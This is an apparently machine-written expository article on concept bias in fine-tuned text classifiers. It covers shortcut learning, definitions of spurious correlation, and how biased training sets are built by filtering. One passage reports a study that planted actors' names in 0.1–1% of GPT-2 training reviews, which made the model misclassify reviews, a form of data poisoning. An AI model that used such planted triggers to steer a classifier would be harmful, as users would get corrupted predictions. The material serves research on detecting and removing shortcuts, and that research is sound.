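# Concept bias in fine-tuned text classifiers

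## Fine-tuned review classifiers and the shortcuts they learn

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set. It has concept bias when the mere mention of a subject, such as food in a restaurant review, shifts its predictions towards one label even though the true label stays the same. This bias usually comes from the training data. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of food as a sign of a positive review.

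Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) say they are the first to study spurious correlations at the concept level. Their paper, *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, illustrates the problem with five short reviews. Two training reviews, about a burger and a bar's salsa, mention food and are labelled positive. Two more, about an airport and a business that closed for months, don't mention food and are labelled negative. The fifth, a test review, complains that "The Thai steak is overdressed and underwhelming", but the classifier labels it positive. The words "Thai steak" appear in none of the training reviews, so memorizing them cannot explain the error, but a learned association between food and positive labels can. The example is only an illustration, with no named model or measurement. The test review also says that the french dip looked delicious, which might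 push any classifier towards positive.

### How a language model becomes a review classifier

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words in ordinary text. This first round of training, called pre-training, needs a lot of text but no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides.

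Fine-tuning, the second round of training, adds one output layer to the pre-trained network and continues training on labelled examples. For two labels, the new layer of the smaller BERT model has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the network below it. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Each label in the training data applies to a whole review, and nothing marks which words justify it.

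In sentiment classification, the label is the writer's verdict. Zhou and colleagues used film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, which have two labels (0 for negative, 1 for positive), and Amazon shoe reviews and restaurant reviews from a dataset called CeBaB, which have five (from 0 for most negative to 4 for most positive). When they needed to group the five labels into two, they counted 3 and 4 as positive and the rest, including the middle label 2, as negative. The training sets ranged from 7,350 reviews for CeBaB to 70,117 for shoes. They fine-tuned every weight of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and adapted the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

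Prompting is an alternative to fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhou and colleagues used a form of prompting called in-context learning, giving GPT-3.5 an instruction, eight labeled reviews as examples, and then the review to classify. This approach does not by itself remove concept bias, because the examples in a prompt can be lopsided too. For example, a prompt might list four food reviews, all positive, followed by four reviews of other things, all negative.

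Large prompted models have taken over only some of this work. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On IMDB, the best prompted model scored 96.5 and the best fine-tuned model 94.8 on macro F1, which weights the classes equally. On SST-2, a set of short film-review phrases, fine-tuned BERT and Claude with worked examples tied at 94.4. Costs differed much more than scores. A million IMDB requests cost about $12 with DistilBERT and $843 with GPT-4o, even without worked examples in the prompt.

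*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the predictors of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer and needs no training. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. LoRA fine-tuning of a 27-billion-parameter open model, using 500 labelled examples and a validation set, closed a median 97% of the gap between prompted Jev and the papers' methods across 13 configurations. Where the prompt fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan most often attributed the failure to an annotation convention that isn't stated in the label's name. A fine-tuned model can learn such a convention from the labelled examples alone, and it can learn accidental patterns the same way, such as an association between food and praise.

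### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not a reason for the label. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", a name that correlates with favourable film reviews but does not itself express approval. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives "performances" as another example. Both examples are single words, but a text can mention a concept such as food in many different words, so searching for one word is not enough to find it.

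A shortcut is a prediction rule that a model learns from such a correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its best-known example, an image network recognises cows on grassland but misses a cow on a beach, because it had used grass as the cue. The usual test set does not expose this problem, because researchers normally create the training and test sets by splitting a single collection at random. Cows appear on grass about as often in both sets, so the grass rule scores well on both.

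*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mechanisms that could explain why food and praise occur together in reviews, all of which produce the same pattern in a table of counts. The label may generate the feature, as when people who enjoyed a meal list the dishes. A common cause may drive both. For example, restaurants might earn better ratings than airports, and their reviews mention food more often. Selection may also produce the link, if whoever assembled the dataset kept more of the favourable food reviews. The restaurant examples are illustrations; Grunenwald and colleagues planted artificial cues in other kinds of text.

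### Why lower training error favours the shortcut

Take 1,000 training reviews, half of them positive, with the following counts.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Does not mention food | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A rule that labels a review positive if it mentions food and negative otherwise gets 320 + 420 = 740 reviews right, or 74%, where guessing gets 50%. Using only the subject also lowers the loss. A classifier that gives every review an even chance has an average loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), while one that predicts "80% positive" for food reviews and "30% positive" for the others has an average loss of 0.567, without any information about what the writer thought of the meal. The rule would again score about 74% on a random test split from the same source, but it drops to 50% on a test set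 where half the food reviews and half the others are positive.

Real classifiers also use the other words, and a naive Bayes classifier shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. It starts from the odds of the labels, multiplies in one factor for each piece of evidence, and treats those pieces as independent given the label. The labels start even. Food occurs in 320 of the 500 positive reviews (64%) and in 80 of the 500 negative ones (16%), so a mention of food is 4 times as likely in a positive review. Now suppose a complaint about a steak arrives, and its other words favour negative by 3 to 1:

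odds of positive to negative = (500/500) × (0.64/0.16) × (1/3) = 4/3

The classifier wrongly labels the review positive, with a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. Without the food factor, the odds of positive would be 1 to 3, and the classifier would correctly label it negative. The opposite error occurs in reviews that never mention food. Food is absent from 84% of negative reviews but only 36% of positive ones, so its absence multiplies the odds of positive by 3/7. If the words in a positive airport review favour positive by 2 to 1, the lack of food changes the odds to 6 to 7, which slightly favour negative.

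Positive was the better guess for the steak complaint on this training set. If the independence assumption holds, 4 in 7 reviews with the same evidence are positive, and a classifier that ignored food would make more mistakes on them. The shortcut lowers overall accuracy only on reviews where mentioning food no longer correlates with praise, but it causes errors on complaints about food in both settings.

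This simple classifier illustrates the incentive, but transformers, the kind of network that BERT and its successors use, interpret words in context instead of multiplying fixed factors. If the rest of a review already settles the label, the food signal adds almost nothing, and a good network may not rely on it much. Naive Bayes also needs someone to mark which reviews mention food. A fine-tuned network has no such mark, so the label that the training data associated with burgers must extend to "Thai steak" in some other way. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network gives related expressions similar internal representations, so that a label associated with some of them spreads to the rest. That is plausible, but similar representations alone would not prove that a shortcut depends on them.

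Grunenwald and colleagues found direct evidence that the incentive operates on neural representations. They kept DistilBERT's weights fixed and trained only a linear output layer, across three text datasets and the mechanisms above. They compared ordinary training, which minimises average error, with a method that penalises features whose link to the label varies between parts of the training data. On data with the same shortcut as in training, ordinary training did better in all nine configurations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, which is roughly the benefit of using the shortcut. On data with the shortcut reversed, it did worse in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, which is the harm from relying on it. The researchers made the cues strong on purpose, and in one set-up they corrupted 20% of the labels so that the genuine signal would not dominate, so neither range measures how large the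 effect is in ordinary reviews.

A cue also doesn't have to be common for a classifier to learn it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the sentiment. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name that always went with one label, the model misclassified every test review in which the name contradicted the true sentiment. They also tried names that went with their usual label 80% of the time, the same proportion as food in the table above. At a frequency of 0.1%, those names still lowered accuracy on the contradicting reviews by 4 points. A name is an easier cue to learn than a subject with hundreds of wordings, so food could well have to appear in more reviews to have the same effect.

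### Imbalance, biased predictions and causal use

Researchers use these terms loosely. Zhou and colleagues define a concept-level spurious correlation to include both the lopsided labels and the model's reliance on them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes concept bias as the development of unintended shortcuts in prediction. It helps to distinguish patterns in the data, patterns in the predictions and what the model uses, because each can be present without the next.

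Concept-label imbalance is a property of the data, so counting is enough to find it. In the 1,000 reviews, 80% of those that mention food are positive, compared with 50% overall. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as this kind of imbalance, where the probability of a label given some attribute differs from its overall probability. The definition is convenient but broad, since it also covers the word "terrible", which is a good reason to call a review negative.

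A model does not always exploit a large imbalance. The odds ratio is a common measure of an imbalance's strength. For food in the table, it is (320 × 420) / (80 × 180), or about 9.3. Ravuru and Srivastava examined MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, but their test did not show that BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, causally used it.

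Concept bias is a property of the model's predictions. To look for it, researchers compare texts that have the same true label but differ in whether they mention the concept. The Bias@C score of Zhou and colleagues summarises these comparisons. If a classifier gets 25% of the negative food reviews wrong and only 5% of the other negative reviews, its predictions lean positive when a review mentions food. But the mention of food may not be the reason. Perhaps people who complain about a meal also tend to praise one of the dishes, as the writer of the Thai steak review did, and mixed reviews are harder to classify whatever their subject.

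A classifier uses a mention causally if the mention itself changes the prediction, which can be tested by changing the mention and leaving the rest of the text alone. Eshuijs and colleagues did this by replacing one actor's name with another's. After training with planted names in 0.3% of the reviews, GPT-2 correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% with the name that had accompanied negative reviews in training. Its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when they inserted the name that had accompanied positive reviews.

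The evidence for shortcuts is weaker in sentiment data without planted cues. Ravuru and Srivastava found word patterns in SST-2 and IMDB that were strongly associated with one label, with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test 5 patterns on SST-2 and 8 on IMDB, and removing them did not significantly change BERT's predictions in any case. These results do not rule out shortcuts in sentiment classifiers. Many of the patterns were sentiment words, and the edits had to preserve the meaning of the text, so a rewritten review would still express the same opinion. The test also covered only one training run of one model. Their method, UNMASK, handles only patterns that a line of code can check exactly. They say this excludes topics, so the method could not test whether the classifier relied on food as a subject.

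## What counts as a concept, and when its link to a label is spurious

A single word is the easiest feature to study, because a program can find every review that contains it. Wang and Culotta built a method for sorting words into spurious and genuine ones. They call a word's link to a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. "Masterpiece" meets that definition, but "Spielberg", the example they used, does not. The weight a classifier gives a word doesn't show whether the link is genuine. In a simple classifier they fitted to sentences from film reviews, "Seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, had a larger weight than "failure".

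### Sorting spurious words from genuine ones

Ideally, one would replace the word in many sentences and see how often the correct label changes. That would take too many rewrites, so Wang and Culotta searched their data for sentences that were already near-copies of each other. Researchers call this matching, and use it to estimate the effect of a treatment when they cannot run an experiment. For each sentence containing a word, they took up to five words on either side, represented this context with BERT, and found the most similar context in a sentence without the word. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the estimated effect is:

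effect of a word = average of (label of the sentence with the word − label of its match)

One positive sentence begins "it's refreshing to see a movie that". Its closest match has "rare" in place of "refreshing" and is negative, so the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. A positive sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive sentence about one "under the direction of kevin", so that pair contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

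Many words have no close match, which makes the average unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words. The classifier's inputs were the estimated effect, the closeness of the matches and several related features. For film reviews, the closeness of the matches had a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8).

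The word classifier reached an AUC of 0.823 on Wikipedia comments but only 0.657 on Kindle reviews. AUC is the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5, and at 0.657 it would put about one such pair in three in the wrong order. Some errors came from genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. Removing the words it classified as spurious still improved a sentiment classifier's performance on sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label, by up to 20% on film reviews and 30% on Kindle reviews, but lowered it by about 20% on sentences where they pointed to the right one.

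The method extends human judgement to new words, but people first had to decide which words in the training list were good reasons for a label. Concepts require the same kind of judgement, and it is harder to make.

### What many words share

Unlike a name, a concept has no fixed wording. In the Amazon shoe reviews of Zhou and colleagues, the words most closely tied to "size" include "small", "sizing" and "9m". They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a word and a concept occur together than chance would predict:

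PMI(word, concept) = log [ P(word and concept) / (P(word) × P(concept)) ]

If a word appears in 1% of reviews and a concept in 20%, they would appear together in 0.2% of reviews by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.8%, the ratio is 4. The measure favours rare words, which probably explains why "swedish" and "(55)" appear in the list for "style".

Studying concepts can reveal an imbalance that is hard to see in individual words. For example, a dataset might contain 400 food reviews that name 200 different dishes, with two reviews per dish. Two reviews are too few to show whether "lasagna" goes with praise, but if 320 of the 400 are positive, the imbalance for food as a whole is clear.

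To test whether a few words could account for the bias, Zhou and colleagues masked the ten words with the highest PMI for each concept and fine-tuned DistilBERT again. For "music" in film reviews, their bias score, where zero means no measured bias, fell from 12.07 to 8.28 points. The shortcut evidently didn't depend on those ten words alone. But many other musical words remained, so a classifier that had learned a separate association for each of them could give the same result as one that had learned something about music in general.

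They also looked at how a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on shoe reviews represents fewer than 30 of the top words for size, colour and style. They found four small clusters and interpreted each as a concept, although the words came from only three concepts. This fits their suspicion that a label spreads through similar representations, but the sample is small and comes from one dataset.

### How language models choose and mark concepts

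Most review datasets do not record which concepts each text mentions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list the concepts in the texts, then took the most frequent ones whose presence they judged should not affect the label. These were size, colour and style for shoe reviews; acting, comedy and music for film reviews; and food, price and service for Yelp reviews. They applied the same procedure to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, and chose country and history. CeBaB already had human labels for service, food and ambiance.

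GPT-3.5 then marked every text. Each prompt contained five worked examples, the candidate concepts and five texts, with an instruction to pick only concepts "explicitly mentioned" in each text or to answer "none". The researchers ran the procedure twice with some randomness in the output and kept only the examples and marks that both runs agreed on. This removes unstable answers, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. It may also remove borderline mentions, which would make the remaining texts tidier than ordinary reviews.

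To check the marks, they had GPT-3.5 label "service" again in CeBaB. Its labels matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, while CeBaB's five human annotators had an average agreement of 92.9%. That is reassuring for service in restaurant reviews, but they did not report a similar check for any other concept, and some are probably harder. A reviewer who complains about a waiter is clearly discussing service, but it's less clear whether "these go with everything" mentions style.

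Overall accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are divided between the labels. Suppose 1,000 reviews are split evenly between positive and negative, and 250 of each mention service. If the model misses 50 of the positive reviews that mention service and makes no other mistake, its accuracy is 95%. But it finds 200 positive and 250 negative reviews that mention service, so the share of these that are positive appears to be about 44% instead of 50%. To rule this out, a check of the marks would need to report accuracy separately for each label.

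In *CURE*, which introduces a method for removing concept shortcuts, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the newer GPT-4o to assign each text one concept and merge the concepts into broader groups. They built their biased training data from the concepts with the highest mutual information with the label, meaning those most informative about whether a review was positive. They assumed that the concepts don't cause the labels, but choosing concepts this way makes that assumption less safe, because a good reason for a label is also highly informative about it.

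### Whether the chosen concepts are neutral

Zhou and colleagues selected concepts on the premise that mentioning one should not affect the label. This looks reasonable for colour. The words most closely tied to it in the shoe reviews include "taupe", "maroon", "teal" and "white", which are weak evidence of whether the buyer was happy.

The list for style, by contrast, includes "stylish", "comfort" and "frumpy", which express opinions. A classifier has good reason to treat "stylish" as evidence for a positive label, even though the word also marks the review as one that mentions style. When DistilBERT was trained on the original shoe reviews, style had a bias score of 11.56 points, among the largest in the study. Masking the top ten words, including these three, lowered the score only to 10.29. Those ten words therefore explain little of the score, though other opinion words may contribute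 to it.

Size is a subtler case. In the original data, more of the reviews that mention size are negative than positive, even though terms like "small" and "9m" aren't opinions in themselves. This is likely because buyers often bring up size when a shoe didn't fit, so the bad fit causes both the complaint and the mention. Buyers whose shoes fit well have less reason to discuss size, so a mention of it is real evidence of a problem. But a classifier that relied on this correlation alone would wrongly predict a negative review from a buyer who writes that the size was perfect.

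Mentioning a subject is different from giving an opinion about it. "We had the soup" mentions food, while "the soup was delicious" also judges it. Only the second should affect a sentiment classifier's prediction. A yes-or-no mark for "food" treats both sentences alike, so its correlation with the label reflects both the writer's choice of subject and their opinion of it.

### No single feature should predict the label

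Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious in the first place. The strictest view comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, who argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. They start from the premise that a text gets its meaning from many pieces in combination, and that each piece alone says little about the whole. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. They conclude that data meant to test understanding should make every feature uninformative by itself. With two labels, this means:

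P(positive | feature) = 0.5, for every feature

One way to model bias is to imagine a person who draws texts from a balanced population. When a text pairs the feature with the less favoured label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. The favoured label's share among texts with the feature is then 1/(2 − r). If 80% of food reviews are positive, r is 0.75, as if the person had rejected three quarters of the negative ones.

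A standard test tells such an imbalance from chance. For n texts with the feature, of which a share p is positive:

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

The 400 food reviews with 320 positives give z = 0.3/0.025 = 12, far above the value of about 2 that researchers usually treat as significant. But 40,000 reviews with only 51% positives give z = 4, so in a large enough dataset almost any feature will fail the test. Gardner and colleagues ran a version of this test on SNLI, which, like MNLI, is a dataset of sentence pairs. The words most strongly linked to its neutral label were "for" and "to".

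Small imbalances like these still appear to affect models. Gardner and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on SNLI and gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it with the 50 weakest. On average, the model gave the label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the strongly linked words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

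The main weakness of this view for sentiment classification is that its conclusion depends on the classifier's purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" is helpful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately, and many people who fine-tune a review classifier have that aim. Their criterion also treats "delicious" and "pizza" alike if both correlate with praise. They admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They mostly used words, so applying the criterion to a subject that can be worded in hundreds of ways extends it beyond most of the cases they considered.

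### Irrelevant changes should not alter the prediction

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, look at what a classifier does when part of its input changes. If someone edits "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", the predicted sentiment should stay the same. They write Z for the factor that should not matter, here the cuisine, and X(z) for the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if:

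f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), for all values z and z′

Under this definition, the cuisine can still be correlated with the label. If the Mexican restaurants in the data are better, their reviews can be more positive, but an invariant classifier will not use that correlation.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows with a toy grammar that an uninformative feature and an irrelevant one are different things. Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective. Pizza and sushi are equally common subjects, but pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints:

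P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, and pizza fails Gardner and colleagues' test. But "the pizza was delicious" stays positive when "pizza" is replaced with "sushi", so the label doesn't depend on the subject.

A word can also matter to the label without being correlated with it. For example, four endings might be equally common: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. "Delicious" then occurs equally often with each label, and so does "wasn't". Each passes Gardner and colleagues' test because it is uninformative alone, but changing either one reverses the label. A classifier that ignored "delicious" because it was uncorrelated with the label would be useless here.

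Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious link in the causal sense, and that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the task. Veitch and colleagues agree that the analyst has to judge. They say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict sentiment depends on the application. So they define exactly what it means for a classifier to ignore food, but someone must first decide that it should.

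A harder objection is that the same words can express both the irrelevant factor and the verdict. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into the part that Z doesn't influence, the part that Z influences but that isn't causally connected with the label, and the part connected with both. If Z is food, "delicious" belongs to the last part, because reviewers use it only when discussing food and mean it as praise. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant classifier excludes this shared part even when it would be useful in every setting. Strict invariance to food would thus discard "delicious" along with "pizza". They call an association purely spurious only if, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z doesn't influence contains all the text's remaining information about the label, which is clearly not true of food in restaurant reviews.

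Invariance isn't enough for a good classifier, since one that labels every review positive is invariant to every change. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the true label. Changing "Mexican" to "Indian" tests invariance, while changing "tasty" to "bland" tests sensitivity.

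Nobody can observe how the same review would have read with a different subject, but Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. When the label shapes the text, as a reviewer's verdict shapes a review, an invariant classifier's predictions must be statistically independent of Z among texts with the same true label. Zhou and colleagues' condition for an unbiased classifier compares only averages. For each true label, the model should give the correct answer the same average probability whether or not the text mentions the concept.

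A classifier can meet the condition without being invariant, because errors in individual texts can cancel out. Failing the condition is also not quite proof that the classifier relies on the concept, because the derivation assumes that the part of the text that Z doesn't influence has no other statistical link to Z. That assumption would be false if complaints about food tend to come in mixed reviews.

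### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two quite different kinds of feature. A director's name is irrelevant to the sentiment of a review. The word "not" is different, because even a perfect reader needs it, although it doesn't settle the label without the words around it. They separate such cases with two probabilities:

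probability of necessity = P(replacing the feature changes the label | the text has the feature and the label)

probability of sufficiency = P(adding the feature produces the label | the text has neither)

In their example, the film title "Titanic" scores zero on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. "The movie is brilliant" is close to sufficient, because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. They define spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. They then use necessity to divide spurious features into irrelevant ones and ones a model must still use.

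Whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary for predicting the label affects what a remedy can achieve. Joshi and colleagues created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" mostly to MNLI examples with one label. They compared it with word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first, which is often necessary. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa on one group of examples and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, accuracy was similar in both groups. With overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had no correlation with the label in training, because classifying the two groups required different knowledge. Food reviews may also express opinions in their own vocabulary, so balancing the labels need not produce equal accuracy on reviews that mention food and those that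 don't.

Tests of necessary features are also hard to interpret. A test that keeps word overlap high while changing the correct label must also change something else in the sentences. On high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, RoBERTa got 56.2% right in a purpose-built test set and 93.6% in MNLI. The purpose-built pairs contained constructions that are rare in MNLI, so overlap alone can't explain the low score.

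Joshi and colleagues acknowledge problems with this framework. Read strictly, their definition makes nearly every feature spurious, because some context can override the effect of almost any word, so they suggest treating features with low spuriousness as genuine. Estimating the probabilities requires people to examine edited texts, which is expensive. For a concept, it is also unclear what the edit should be. Replacing "soup" with "salad" leaves food in the review, and deleting the sentence about soup may remove the opinion as well.

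### Food, style and humour

No published study has estimated necessity and sufficiency for these three concepts, so the following table applies the definitions by reasoning.

| Concept | No single predictor | Invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Spurious if food reviews lean towards one label | A bare mention should not matter, but "delicious" should | A bare mention is neither necessary nor sufficient |
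| Style | Spurious if style reviews lean towards one label | Hard to test, because changing "stylish" changes the opinion | Opinion words are often necessary, seldom sufficient |
| Humour | Spurious if humorous reviews lean towards one label | Spurious if the analyst decides that humour should not matter | A joke is seldom necessary or sufficient |

There is a strong case against letting a classifier use the bare mention of food to predict a review's label. A diner who adds "we had the soup" to an angry review is no less angry, so a classifier that changes its answer is making a mistake on any of the three accounts. The case is much weaker for style, because so many of the words that mention style also judge it. A bias score for style could include a fair amount of legitimate evidence, and pushing that score to zero might remove some of it.

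Humour is the most contested of the three. Kocak and colleagues argue that some concept shortcuts, such as humour, deserve strengthening. They note that most of the IMDB reviews GPT-4o marked as humorous were positive, and they say this correlation fits human intent because psychological research links humorous expression with positive emotion. They make a separate case for shortcuts where the data won't change, as when a hospital trains a medical model on its own records and uses it only on its own patients.

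The argument for stable settings is sound, because a correlation that persists will keep improving accuracy, but it would justify using food just as well, so it doesn't make humour special. The argument from human intent is less convincing. It conflicts with Kocak and colleagues' working assumption that concepts have no causal link to the label, and the humour mark is ambiguous. A review might count as humorous because its writer jokes or because it says the film was funny, which is ordinary praise for a comedy. In the first case, good mood may well explain both the jokes and the rating, which would make humour useful evidence of the verdict but not a reason for it. Critics also write very funny reviews of films they hated, and a classifier that had learned to associate humour with positive reviews would tend to call those reviews positive.

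## How concept-biased training sets are made by filtering

A dataset as collected has only one level of concept-label imbalance. To test whether a stronger imbalance makes a classifier more biased, researchers need a second version in which the concept and the label occur together more often. They usually make it by deleting or selecting texts, so that the remaining texts are still written by people. Small differences in which texts they delete can create quite different shortcuts.

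### The datasets and their original imbalance

Zhou and colleagues used five datasets, and later studies of concept bias have used several of them. In the table, the five-label datasets are split into positive and negative as before, and for BoolQ, "positive" means the answer "yes".

| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Concepts with mostly positive labels | Concepts with mostly negative labels |
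|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shoe reviews | 5 | 70,117 | 8,000 | colour, style | size |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 14,956 | 4,000 | acting, comedy, music | none |
| Yelp business reviews | 2 | 34,184 | 4,000 | food, price | service |
| CeBaB restaurant reviews | 5 | 7,350 | 2,000 | service, food, ambiance | none |
| BoolQ questions | 2 | 2,393 | 2,000 | history | country |

Positive labels are the majority for 10 of the 12 review concepts, though most of these majorities are apparently small. Zhou and colleagues describe the labels as balanced for most concepts but uneven for food in Yelp, music in IMDB and style in the shoe reviews.

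A positive majority among the reviews that mention a concept doesn't prove that the concept is linked to the label. If 70% of all shoe reviews were positive, a concept whose reviews were also 70% positive wouldn't help a classifier predict the label. Showing a link requires a comparison with the reviews that don't mention the concept, and Zhou and colleagues don't report the label shares for those reviews. In the datasets with five labels, three labels count as negative and two as positive, so a concept spread evenly over all five would look 60% negative.

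The direction of the bias for service is also not entirely certain. The table above follows the paper's text and fine-tuning results, where service is mostly negative in Yelp and mostly positive in CeBaB, but the results for prompted models reverse the two.

### Deleting complaints or deleting praise

To make a biased training set for one concept, Zhou and colleagues find the majority class among the texts that mention it, then delete those that belong to the other class. They do this separately for each concept, so the Yelp reviews yield three biased sets, for food, price and service. They keep the negative reviews for size in the shoe reviews and service in Yelp, and the positive ones for the other review concepts. In BoolQ, they keep "no" for questions that mention a country and "yes" for those that mention history.

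Because there are five labels, reviews that mention the concept can still have different labels after filtering. In the set for colour, reviews that mention colour can have label 3 or 4, so a classifier can learn to tell mild from strong praise. In the set for size, reviews that mention size can have label 0, 1 or 2.

Zhou and colleagues don't explicitly say what happens to texts that do not mention the concept. Both labels must remain among these texts, because the filtered models still classified at least 88% of the label-balanced IMDB and Yelp reviews without the concept correctly, and a classifier trained on only one label would get 50%. Their statement that the biased dataset "only includes the majority class" therefore can't mean that every text has the same label. The simplest reading is that they kept all the texts without the concept. They released their code and data, so counting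 the labels in one filtered set would settle the matter.

Wang and colleagues used the shoe, IMDB and Yelp reviews with the same concept labels. They were studying reward models, which score answers so that researchers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. So they turned each review into a question about its sentiment, with the correct label as the preferred answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

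They say they followed Zhou and colleagues in making the data more biased, but they describe a different link. They say they filtered the Yelp reviews so that all the positive ones were linked to food. Taken literally, this means they deleted positive reviews that do not mention food and kept every negative review. The table applies both filters to the 1,000 reviews from the earlier example.

| | Food, positive | Food, negative | No food, positive | No food, negative | Total | Share positive |
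|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 320 | 80 | 180 | 420 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 320 | 0 | 180 | 420 | 920 | 54% |
| Wang and colleagues, read literally | 320 | 80 | 0 | 420 | 820 | 39% |

Zhou and colleagues' filter leaves a training set in which every review that mentions food is positive, though many positive reviews don't mention it. Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' description gives a set in which every positive review mentions food, but a fifth of the food reviews are still negative. In that set, the rule that always holds is that reviews without any mention of food are negative.

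The two filters should produce different mistakes. The earlier naive Bayes classifier illustrates this with the same two reviews, the steak complaint and the praise for an airport. Some counts are now zero, which would make the odds infinite or zero, so the calculation adds one to each count, the standard fix.

| Training set | Steak complaint, odds of positive to negative | Airport praise, odds of positive to negative |
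|---|---|---|
| Original | about 4 to 3 | about 6 to 7 |
| Food complaints deleted | about 107 to 1 | about 6 to 7 |
| Praise without food deleted | about 4 to 3 | about 1 to 211 |

Deleting the food complaints makes the error on the steak review far more confident and hardly affects the airport review. Deleting the praise without food has a large effect on the airport review and little on the steak review. A neural network would probably be less extreme, but training pushes it in the same direction. Once the 80 food complaints are deleted, no training example contradicts the rule "food, so positive".

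Bias@C rises whether a classifier wrongly labels food complaints positive or wrongly labels praise for airports negative. Similar scores in the two studies could therefore reflect different shortcuts.

The results of Wang and colleagues are only weak evidence of which filter they used. If they had linked positive reviews to all nine concepts, their ordinary reward model should lean positive whenever a review mentions one of them. It does so for five of the nine. The directions Zhou and colleagues chose, with negative labels for size and for service in Yelp, correctly predict which way the model leans for seven, but nine coin flips would match seven or more about 9% of the time.

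It is also unclear whether Wang and colleagues filtered once per concept or once per dataset. They list their training settings by dataset, and their only worked example is food in Yelp. If they made only one filtered Yelp set, their scores for price and service come from a model trained on data filtered on food. Those scores would measure side effects of the food filter, and neither prediction about their signs would apply.

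### Tying two concepts to two labels

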